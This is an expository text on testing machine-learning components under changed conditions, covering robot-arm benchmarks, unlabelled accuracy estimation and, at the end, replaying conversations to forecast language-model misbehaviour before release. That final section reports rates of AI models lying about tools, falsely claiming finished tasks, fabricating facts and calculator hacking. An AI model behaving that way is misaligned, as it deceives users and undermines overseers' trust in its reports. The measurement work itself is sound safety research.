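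Ten factors with three settings each have 59,049 combinations, far too many to test on a real arm. Software testers often vary all the factors at once, so that every pair of settings occurs together in at least one test. For ten factors, 15 tests are enough. The canteen's tester would have to repeat each test, since the robot won't do exactly the same thing every time, and then investigate any failure to find which pair caused it. This method can miss failures that occur only when three particular settings are combined.

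Each group of conditions then needs its own pass mark, because an average can hide a complete failure. When Chen and colleagues added irrelevant content to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success, although its average success over all 22 changes was 49%. The pass marks can differ, since a failure may do much more harm in some conditions than in others.

Separate pass marks also make it easy to reject a good component by accident. Suppose there are twelve groups, and the component must complete 29 trials in each without a failure, which rules out a failure rate of 10%. A component that fails 1% of the time in every group would pass all twelve only 3% of the time. If the testers run 61 trials per group and allow up to two failures in each, they rule out the same failure rate, but the good component passes all twelve about 75% of the time.

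Someone other than the developers should keep some test conditions secret until the end. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 runs with the same kinds of change as their test. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 22% to 30%. Developers who expect people to move the camera should train for it, but the 93% is then a result for a familiar kind of change and is weak evidence about changes they didn't anticipate.

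*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 80 simulated household tasks, withholds particular objects, textures and 4,000 reworded instructions from training. This tests new examples of the kinds of change included in training. Withholding a whole kind of change is a harder test and closer to moving a robot to a new building. In either case, the conditions are no longer unseen once developers have used the results to fix the component.

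### Real changes, artificial changes and searches

Developers can test a component under changed conditions by using data from places or dates they haven't used before. WILDS, a benchmark from 2021, collected ten datasets of this kind. In one, a model has to identify animals in wildlife camera pictures from new locations. Others use satellite images from later years and tissue slides from a different hospital. A second version of WILDS added unlabeled examples, and Wild-Time, from 2022, focused on changes over time.

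Real data include changes that nobody would have thought to list, in combinations that actually occur. But they don't show very clearly why a component failed. If a tumour detector does worse at a new hospital, the scanner, the staining of the slides and the patients may all have changed at once. Real data also cover only changes that have already happened somewhere, and people have to label the examples.

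Artificial changes make it much easier to find the cause of a failure, because the tester alters one thing and keeps the rest the same. They are easy to make in a simulator, and the tester usually still knows the correct answer. But they include only what somebody thought of, and they may not resemble real ones. Digital blur, for example, isn't quite the same as the effect of grease on a lens.

The third approach is to search for the conditions in which the component does worst. In worst-group testing, the tester divides the cases into groups, such as one for each combination of cup type and camera position, and reports the lowest group score. In a worst-case search, an algorithm keeps adjusting the conditions to make the component fail. Both methods can find weaknesses that nobody anticipated, provided that the groups or adjustable settings cover them. Neither shows how often the bad conditions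 occur, and an unrestricted search may generate images that no camera would produce.

The lowest score is also partly due to bad luck. If a robot's true success rate is 90% in each of 50 groups, and each group gets 20 trials, there is an 89% chance that at least one group scores 75% or lower. The tester should therefore retest the lowest-scoring group and use only the new trials to estimate its success rate.

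### Results from robot arms

Fei and colleagues' benchmark has 10,030 tasks with seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates in percent for five of these kinds and for all seven together. Fei and colleagues tested the first three models, among others. Liu, Sun and colleagues, who built OA-WAM, report the figures for that model and π0.5 in *OA-WAM* (2026).

| Model | Standard LIBERO | Camera moved | New start pose | Objects moved or added | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | All changes |
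|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 68.9 | 58.8 | 85.0 | 53.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 31.9 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 42.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 69.6 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 85.7 |
| OA-WAM | 99.0 | 89.9 | 90.7 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 90.5 |

Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose caused most of the older models' loss in performance. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but some put the camera at twice its normal distance, much further than an accidental knock would move it. The newer models do much better. OA-WAM's final training used only standard LIBERO demonstrations, so it had not been trained on the changes. But LIBERO-Plus had been public since October 2025, so Liu and colleagues had access to the test conditions, and they designed their model specifically to cope with moved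 cameras, objects and starting poses.

A model that ignores its instructions will score about as well when they are reworded, so a high score on reworded instructions does not show that the model follows them. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero. A test in which the right action stays the same should therefore be paired with one in which it changes. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of the second kind by asking five models to grasp, for example, the body of a bottle and not its cap. None of the models ever succeeded. The problem is not universal, since OA-WAM put a newly requested object in the basket in 77% of trials.

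LIBERO-PRO reports lower scores than LIBERO-Plus. OpenVLA and π0 score above 90% on standard LIBERO, but both scored zero when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects far enough. π0.5 still scored 38% on one group of tasks. Some models reached for the place where the object had been in training, even after the researchers had removed it from the scene. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 scored 69% when objects were moved or extra ones were added. The difference is partly because adding objects did little harm, and probably also because of how far the objects were moved. A claim that a model "copes with moved objects" is therefore of little use without the distance.

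#### Lighting and the wrist camera

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) used a realistic simulator to test models trained on recordings of real robots, so even the unchanged scenes were new to the models. On two simple tasks with a banana and a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials under coloured, dim or very bright light and with moving shadows. It succeeded in 85% of trials when the external camera moved, but only 60% when the wrist camera moved. A related model, π0-FAST, succeeded in 45% of trials when the external camera moved and 25% when the wrist camera moved.

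Yang and colleagues also randomly varied the camera and object positions and fitted a statistical model to find which positions were associated with success. For every policy they analysed, successful runs mostly had the wrist camera close to its normal position. Their claim that the models were robust to lighting fits π0.5 but is too general, because the older π0 succeeded in anywhere from 0 to 70% of trials depending on the light. π0 completed only 5% of the full set of 120 tasks, however, so it may have failed for reasons unrelated to lighting. The individual percentages are also rough, as Yang and colleagues estimate that ten trials leave an uncertainty of 19 to 30 percentage points in either direction.

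The wrist camera helps a model cope when the external camera moves, but it is also a weak point because the model learns to depend on it. Fei and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera. It scored 95.3% on standard LIBERO, almost as well as the usual version, but only 10% when the external camera moved, compared with 56% for the usual version. Anyone who fits a wrist camera for this reason should also test what happens when its mounting comes loose.

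#### Trials on a real arm

Liu and colleagues tested some of the same changes on a physical robot arm that had to put a cup on a tray. They compared OA-WAM with π0.5 and Fast-WAM, another recent model. Each figure is the number of successes in 20 trials.

| Condition | π0.5 | Fast-WAM | OA-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| External camera moved | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| New start pose | 6 | 12 | 18 |
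| Similar-looking cup added | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Cup partly hidden from external camera | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Different tablecloth | 13 | 16 | 19 |

The order of difficulty is much the same as in the simulations, with the camera and starting pose among the hardest changes and the tablecloth the easiest, which supports the simulated tests. Twenty trials are enough to show that moving the camera lowered π0.5's success rate, since chance alone would very rarely take it from 14 successes to 4. OA-WAM's fall from 19 to 15 on this task is inconclusive, because a difference at least that large would arise about 18% of the time with no real effect. It also fell from 20 to 14 in a second task, so there probably is an effect. None of these trials included moving the wrist camera, which was the change that mattered most in RoboLab.

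#### Clutter and collisions

RoboPRO puts obstacles where the arm has to move around them. π0.5 succeeded in 70% of trials with a clear table and 61% with a crowded one. Li and colleagues also counted how often it succeeded without pushing another object or pressing hard on the furniture, and that rate fell from 66% to 48%. Most benchmarks would count a trial as a full success even if the robot knocked over a bottle while delivering a cup. The first six obstacles caused most of the decline, and going up to fifteen added little.

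These models were trained on both clear and cluttered scenes. When Li and colleagues trained π0.5 only on clear scenes and tested it on twelve of the tasks, its success rate was 71% on a clear table and 24% on a cluttered one. A developer who tested only on clear tables would have missed this drop.

Reworded instructions reduced success by 6 to 8 points in RoboPRO, while visual changes did not reduce it. The visual results appear to contradict those of LIBERO-Plus because the two benchmarks made different visual changes. RoboPRO altered the lighting, blurred the picture slightly and shifted it by up to five pixels, but never moved the camera to a new position. The benchmarks agree fairly well when we compare particular changes rather than categories such as "visual".

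### Checking that the change reached the component

*Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026) reports a test of four policies on a cheap robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 trials at 519 lux and 19 of 40 at 45 lux. This doesn't establish that they can cope with the dark, because the camera equalised the drop in light.

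Although the room was 11.5 times darker, the average brightness of the recorded images fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. Both cameras were set to adjust their exposure automatically, which most likely made up for the missing light. This is a plausible inference, because Cowling read the settings after the trials and did not repeat the trials with the exposure locked.

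A buyer can conclude from the trials that the whole system, including its cameras, is unlikely to lose 20 points or more in a dim room, though it could still lose 10. The trials don't show what would happen if the policies received dark pictures, as they might if the cameras' settings changed. Cowling notes that these settings can reset without warning when somebody reconnects a camera. To test the policy itself, a tester would have to lock the exposure at the value used in training.

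Light-meter readings could also be misleading when they matched. The bright room had a similar light level to the training recordings, but its front-camera images were 47% more saturated than the training images, while the images from the dim room were a close match. Cowling therefore recommends logging the camera settings and comparing the images with the training data in every block of trials. The same kind of check makes sense for other changes. For example, if a tester delays the commands to a motor but a buffer absorbs the delay, a pass shows only that the buffer works.

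Differences between simulated and real cameras may also help explain why studies disagree about lighting. Simulators often alter the picture directly, with no automatic exposure to correct it. In Xu and colleagues' simulated tests, the strongest lighting change reduced the score of the best model on one grasping task from 80% to 15%. A real camera might have removed much of that change before the image reached the model, or it might have added glare and noise that the simulator left out.

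### Whether ordinary scores predict the results

Tests under changed conditions cost a lot, so it would be convenient if ordinary test scores predicted how they would turn out. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that they often do. They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on ordinary test data along one axis and its accuracy on shifted data along the other. For a wide range of image models, the points lay close to a line:

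shifted accuracy ≈ a + b × ordinary accuracy

The correlation between accuracy under ordinary and new conditions held across different model designs and amounts of training, and for the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS. If models with ordinary accuracies of 80% and 90% got 60% and 74% on photographs from a new place, a straight line through those results would give about 67% for a model at 85%. Miller and colleagues stretch the scale near 0 and 100%, which changes this estimate slightly. Accuracy can still drop a lot when the correlation is strong, because the whole line may lie well below equal accuracy. Finding the line also requires first testing other models on labelled data from the new conditions.

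Even in the original study, the correlation was weaker for some artificial changes and for tissue slides. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases in which models with better ordinary scores do worse after the shift. The pneumonia models described earlier behaved this way when the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can produce the same result. A model can fit those labels by using irrelevant details of the examples, which may do little harm until the details change. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when the training data contain a misleading cue, accuracies on different subgroups follow a curve rather than a line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes checking for a line without new labels by measuring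 how often models agree with each other.

Recent robot results are mixed on how well ordinary scores predict scores under changed conditions. Liu and colleagues list standard LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus scores for eleven models, and the correlation between the two is only about 0.4. It rises to nearly 0.6 if we use log odds, which spread out scores close to 100%. For the seven models in LIBERO-MOR the correlation is about 0.85, so the ordinary score is quite a good guide. Even so, two of those seven both have an ordinary score of 95.0% but score 57% and 50% under changed conditions. Xu and colleagues found a much larger gap between two models on a task that involved toggling part of an object. The models scored 85% and 79% in normal light, but under the strongest lighting change one scored 83% and the other 11%.

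RoboPRO's three models ranked in the same order on clear and crowded tables, and RoboLab ranked four models in the same order as RoboArena, a benchmark on real robots. These results are encouraging, but two rankings would match by chance one time in six with three models and one time in 24 with four. Ordinary scores still seem good enough for rejecting a model that is clearly worse than the rest. They are a poor way to choose between two models that both score above 95%, because a feature such as the wrist camera can add less than two points to the ordinary score but 46 points to the score when the external camera moves.

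## Estimating performance in new conditions from existing data

Testers can often collect inputs from the new conditions before anyone knows the right answers. A hospital may have thousands of X-rays on file, for example, but a radiologist would have to read each one again to check a model's output. Several methods combine such unlabelled inputs with older, labelled test results to estimate how accurate a component will be in the new conditions. Each relies on an assumption about what has changed.

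### Importance weighting

Suppose a component uses camera pictures of a car park to report whether each bay is free. Its test set has 900 daytime pictures, of which it gets 98% right, and 100 night pictures, of which it gets 80% right. That makes 962 correct out of 1,000, or 96.2%. The car park then begins to stay open late, and half of the new pictures are taken at night.

As before, s(x) is the probability that the component succeeds on input x, and its accuracy in use is the average of s(x) under P_use(x). Nobody has labels for the new pictures, but we can multiply and divide by P_test(x):

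r_use = Σ P_use(x) s(x) = Σ P_test(x) w(x) s(x)

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_test(x)

The second sum is an average over the test distribution, for which labels exist. Let cᵢ be 1 if the component got test case i right and 0 if it didn't. The estimate is then

r_use ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ

Each daytime picture has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.556, and each night picture a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 882 correct daytime pictures contribute 490 and the 80 correct night pictures contribute 400, so the estimate is 890 out of 1,000, or 89%.

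The weights make the estimate less precise, because 100 night pictures now account for half of it. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) = 360

Even 360 is slightly too high, because results vary more at night. The 95% interval runs from about 85% to 93%, about as wide as it would be with 240 random pictures from the new conditions. Another 900 daytime pictures would hardly narrow it, but another 100 night pictures would reduce the margin of error from about 4 points to 3.

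Analysts can't count how often each possible picture occurs, as they can with day and night, so they usually train a second classifier to tell the test inputs from the new ones. If the two sets are the same size and this classifier gives a picture a probability g(x) of being new, the picture's weight is g(x)/(1 − g(x)). A picture with a probability of 80% therefore gets a weight of 4. Analysts often cap large weights to keep a few pictures from dominating the estimate, but a cap also pulls the estimate back towards the old conditions. In the car park, capping the weights at 3 and rescaling would give an estimate of 91%.

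Weighting fails if the test left out a condition. Suppose 10% of the new pictures show fog, and the rest are half day and half night. P_test(x) is zero for fog, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and the test has no fog pictures to weight. The other 90% of pictures contribute 80.1 points to the accuracy, so the true figure could be anywhere from 80.1% to 90.1%, depending on the accuracy in fog.

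The weighted estimate also fails under concept shift. Suppose the operator decides that a bay with an abandoned shopping trolley in it no longer counts as free. If 3% of pictures show such a bay, and the component used to get them right, its accuracy falls from 89% to 86%. The weights depend only on the pictures, so the estimate stays at 89%.

### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

Under label shift, the weights are ratios of outcome probabilities, P_use(y)/P_test(y), instead of ratios of input probabilities. The two kinds of weight can give very different performance estimates, and it may not be possible to tell from the new inputs which kind is right.

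The apple sorter from earlier catches 90% of bruised apples and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. When 2% of the apples are bruised, it rejects 67 in every 1,000 and is right about 94.9% of them. Now suppose it starts rejecting 135 in every 1,000, and this is all anyone knows. There are two simple explanations:

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | More apples are bruised | More apples look bruised, and the same share of those are |
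| Sound apples rejected, per 1,000 | 45 | 99 |
| Bruised apples accepted, per 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 89.9% |

The customer is worse off under label shift, even though accuracy is higher. A grower who knows it hailed last week has some reason, independent of the sorter's output, to choose the first explanation.

The same problem arises with photographs, although they contain far more information than a count of rejected apples. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that even perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs can't determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy unless an assumption about the shift also determines P(Y|X) in the new conditions. So no single method can work for every kind of shift. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution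 Shift* (2026) adds that the kind of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

Collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't help either. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, showed this for classifiers that return a set of plausible answers when they are unsure. Their proof compares two possible worlds with the same old data and the same new inputs, but where some of those inputs belong to different classes in each world. Even an unlimited supply of unlabelled inputs couldn't distinguish the two worlds, so a method without new labels must behave identically in both. If it is to be reliable in both, its sets must be larger than necessary in one.

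This limits what can be guaranteed, but an estimate made without labels is still often close to the truth when the shift happens to suit the method.

### Estimates from the component's confidence

Most classifiers give each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is the classifier's confidence. Three simple methods estimate accuracy from confidence. The numbers below are invented for the car park, where the true accuracy in the new conditions is 89%.

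1. Average confidence takes the mean confidence on the new pictures. If that is 94%, the estimate is 94%.
2. Difference of confidences first measures how overconfident the component is on labelled test data. If its mean confidence there was 98.2% and its accuracy 96.2%, the gap is 2 points. Subtracting this from 94% gives 92%.
3. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, looks for a confidence level that 96.2% of the labelled test pictures exceed, matching the accuracy on those pictures. Suppose this threshold is 0.71. If 90% of the new pictures exceed 0.71, the estimate is 90%.

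Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, compared these methods on three image classifiers. They trained two on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs, which they altered to make some classes much rarer than others. They tested these two under 95 artificial corruptions. The third classifies skin lesions, and they tested it on seven image collections from other institutions. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

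| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 11.7 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| ATC | 4.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| ATC with a threshold for each class | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Li and colleagues' combination of methods | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Average confidence is close to useless here because neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar inputs. The unbalanced training data probably made this worse. ATC does much better, although its error doubles on the skin lesions, the only task in the table with a real change of source. The combination has the smallest errors, but Li and colleagues used a different mix of methods for each task, which may make it look somewhat better than it is.

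Overall accuracy is also the easiest measure to estimate. The combination's estimates of sensitivity, the share of each class that the classifier detects, were still off by an average of 15.8 points across the three tasks. An estimate that rough is of little use to a clinic that wants to know how many melanomas the model would miss. When the new CIFAR-10 data contained only the two rarest classes, the ordinary methods' accuracy estimates were off by 27 points, and those from the versions with separate settings for each class were off by 21.7.

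*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found a similar weakness in average confidence. Its errors depended more on changes in the mix of answers the detector gave than did the errors of another method, which compares the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in the training data. Most of the second method's errors stayed below 10 points, but it is presumably less accurate when the true mix of labels changes.

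All of these methods need the relation between confidence and correctness to carry over to the new conditions. It won't if the component is wrong with high confidence. The parking component would report the same high confidence as before that a bay with a trolley in it was free, so its confidence would not reveal the new rule. Li and colleagues say that their tool offers no guarantee, and they advise users to label some cases or review them by hand if the estimate falls below the required level, if different measures of confidence disagree, or if the estimated mix of classes has moved far from the old one.

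### Outcomes known only for selected cases

Sometimes even the old data have labels for only some cases, and people chose which ones. A hospital knows whether a patient's troponin was raised, a sign of heart muscle damage, only if a doctor ordered the test. Doctors order it for patients they are worried about, so a model's results on tested patients may differ from its results on all patients.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, corrected for this and for covariate shift together. Let L be the model's error on a patient, D be 1 if the outcome is known and 0 otherwise, and π(x) the probability that doctors test a patient with characteristics x. The expected error in the new hospital is the average, over patients in the old one, of

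[P_use(x) / P_test(x)] × [D / π(x)] × L

If doctors test 80% of older patients and 20% of younger ones, each tested older patient counts for 1.25 patients and each tested younger patient for 5. If younger patients are also twice as common in the new hospital, each tested younger patient counts for 10. Weights this large make the estimate unstable. Ulichney and Coston therefore also train a model to predict the error for each kind of patient, average its predictions over the new hospital's patients, and use the weighted data only to correct that average. Moderate mistakes in the weights or the predictions then affect the estimate much less.

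They tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In the first experiment, they kept the real patient records but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error. Their method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for covariate shift overstated the error at each hospital, and the overstatement grew as testing depended more strongly on patients' characteristics. At one hospital, the uncertainty was too large to show which method was closest to the true error overall.

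The second experiment used real laboratory results. For BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, the uncorrected error was well below the corrected estimate at two of the three hospitals. This shows that the correction can make a large difference, but not that it was right, because nobody knows what the results would have been for patients whose doctors didn't order the test.

The method makes the usual assumption that P(Y|X) hasn't changed, and also assumes that every kind of patient had some chance of being tested. The patient records must contain everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the outcome. This last assumption fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks grey and nobody records the patient's appearance. In simulations with an unrecorded influence of this kind, every method, including the new one, became more biased as the influence grew.

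### Changed customers and broken pipelines

A fault in the software that prepares the inputs can also change them, even if the world has stayed the same, as with the camera described earlier that stored its colours in the wrong order. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel.

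Customers who listen less are more likely to cancel. If the records show less listening than before, customers may have lost interest, or the software may have failed to match some customers with their listening history and filled in zeros. The unmatched customers are no more likely to cancel than before, but importance weighting treats them like customers who really stopped listening.

Leest and colleagues estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of cancellations it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Optimal transport, the alternative in the table, matches each new record with an old one and gives it the old record's label. It assumes that only the way the data are recorded has changed. The figures are average errors in the estimated score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

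| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their listening data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting estimated performance very well when the customers had changed, but when the records were faulty, it did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

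Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the two changes separately. An engineer first damages the old labelled data in the same way, for example by setting listening to zero for the same share of customers. The engineer then weights those customers to match the new population, using only information that the fault didn't affect, such as country. Running the model on this adjusted data gives the estimate. With missing data in the cancellation case, this method's average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. For F1 on a set of loan records with missing data, however, assuming no change did slightly better.

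The same approach can estimate how much a repair would help. In one week of a simulated twelve-week run, a failed match affected many customer profiles but barely changed the model's performance, while a less noticeable error in the payment data did the most harm. In another week, repairing out-of-date listening figures would have lowered the F1 score.

These results depend on knowing which faults are present. Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves, and when they left some out of the correction, the errors grew. The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled. The cause of that drop is unknown, but it was not one of the introduced faults. The true labels for each week arrived 37 days later.

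### What happens to a certificate after a shift

Some components can withhold an answer when their confidence is low and pass the case to a person. Testers can then certify the precision of the remaining answers, for example that at least 90% are right, using the kind of calculation that bounds a failure rate. A stricter confidence threshold usually raises precision but lowers coverage, the share of cases that get an answer.

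Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested such certificates on CLINC, a collection of requests that a language model must sort by what the user wants. Some requests, 6.25% of the evaluation data, are out of scope, so every answer to them is wrong. When the researchers raised this share to 30%, the precision of a policy certified for 90% fell to 75.3%.

| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
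|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | None | 75.3% | Not given |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the true shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% conditional shift | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% conditional shift | New labels | No certificate | 0% |

Reweighting with the true shares restored the promised precision but left more than half of the requests unanswered. An operator would usually have to estimate the shares, and reweighting with estimated shares missed the 90% target.

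The last two rows concern a form of concept shift. Priye and colleagues turned some confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests, so reweighting had nothing to correct. New labels helped at 5%, but again cut coverage by about half. At 10%, no certificate was possible.

Monitoring was also slow to detect shifts. With labels for 5% of the traffic, a monitor detected a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Two or three extra errors in a hundred labelled answers are hard to distinguish from chance. By the time the evidence is strong, the component has given many more wrong answers.

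Certifying precision again after a shift can take far more labels than it did before, because the shift may leave precision only just above the target. To certify 90% precision for fifty groups of requests at once, with an 80% chance of success for each, testers need 450 answered cases per group if the true error rate is 5%, but 13,407 if it is 9%, which still meets the target.

### Checking the assumptions

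Someone reviewing one of these estimates should first ask which assumption it makes and then look for evidence from outside the calculation.

| Method | Assumption | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | The right answer for each input is as likely as before, and the test covered every kind of input | Effective sample size; any new inputs unlike everything in the test; changes in labelling rules |
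| Weighting by outcome | Only the share of each outcome changed | Whether examples of each outcome look the same at the old and new sites |
| Average confidence | Confidence equals accuracy in the new conditions | Confidence and accuracy on a few labelled new cases |
| Difference of confidences | Overconfidence is the same as in the test | The size of the gap at other sites with labels |
| ATC | The old threshold still gives the right share of errors | The estimate's error at other sites with labels |
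| Correction for selected outcomes | The records explain who was tested, and the usual covariate-shift assumptions hold | How doctors choose; results from a few patients tested at random |
| Reproducing data faults | Engineers have found the important faults, and the unaffected data describe the population change | Missing values, timestamps and software versions; the same raw records run through the old and new pipelines |

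Developers can test several of these methods at once on old data. For example, a hospital group with labels from five sites can hide the labels from one, estimate the accuracy there, and compare the estimate with the accuracy measured with the labels. Repeating this for each site shows how far off each method's estimates tend to be, but only for differences like those between the five sites.

The most direct check is to label a small random sample from the new conditions. These labels can also correct an estimate made from the unlabelled data. Suppose ATC estimates 90% accuracy on 10,000 new pictures. People label 200 of them, chosen at random, and on those 200 ATC estimates 91% while the true accuracy is 88%. Subtracting the 3-point error gives a corrected estimate of 87% for the whole set. Prediction-powered inference is based on this kind of correction, and *Generalized Prediction-Powered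 Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends it to false alarms, missed cases and AUC. The labels remove ATC's bias, and the unlabelled pictures make the result more precise if ATC is reasonably good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Results for each class take more labels. Under Han and colleagues' formula, a classifier with ten classes needs at least 57 labelled cases of each class before its sets of answers can be both informative and certified, with 95% confidence overall, to include the right answer 90% of the time in every class. If one class makes up 1% of cases, finding 57 examples of it means labelling about 5,700 randomly chosen cases.

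Overall accuracy takes much less work to check. For the car park, labelling about 240 randomly chosen new pictures would give as precise an estimate as weighting the 1,000 old ones, without assuming anything about the kind of shift. A person could label them in an afternoon, so there would be little reason to rely on the weights alone. A lender may have to wait years to learn which borrowers default, so it has more reason to use the weights.

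## Replaying and simulating deployment before release

A company about to release a language model has an advantage over the operator of the car park because it has many real conversations with its previous model. It can have the new model answer the same messages before any customer uses the new model. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well it forecasts misbehaviour.

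### How replay works

The method has five steps.

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add anything important to their list and freeze the measures. Each measure is a set of instructions for another language model, which grades the replies. If it flags 12 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.
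5. After release, the same graders check real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Most safety tests before release use prompts written to be difficult or chosen because an earlier model failed on them. These tests show how a model handles hard cases but not how often such cases come up. Replay draws its cases in roughly the proportions that occur in use, so its failure rate is a direct forecast of the rate after release.

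The forecast covers only the kind of traffic in the sample. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data. They excluded conversations from business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and requests from software that calls the model directly. The check after release uses the same graders as the forecast, so if a grader fails to detect some kind of lie, it will fail both times and the forecast will still look accurate.

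### Forecasts for the GPT-5 models

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour, eleven of which concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

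Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One uses the hard prompts from OpenAI's published safety reports, which exist for nine of the categories. The other assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

Replay did well at predicting large changes. Where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 and hard prompts were available, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, and the hard prompts in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content. None of the models had produced any in response to those prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Excluding extremist content, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. A developer can't know before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, replay was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

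The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

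The forecast for lying about tools would have been very useful, since the rate more than tripled and replay predicted the increase almost exactly. But replay did no better overall than assuming no change. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Replay has errors even when nothing has changed, so it is mainly useful when a new model behaves quite differently from the old one.

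According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, the forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every release, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, their figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

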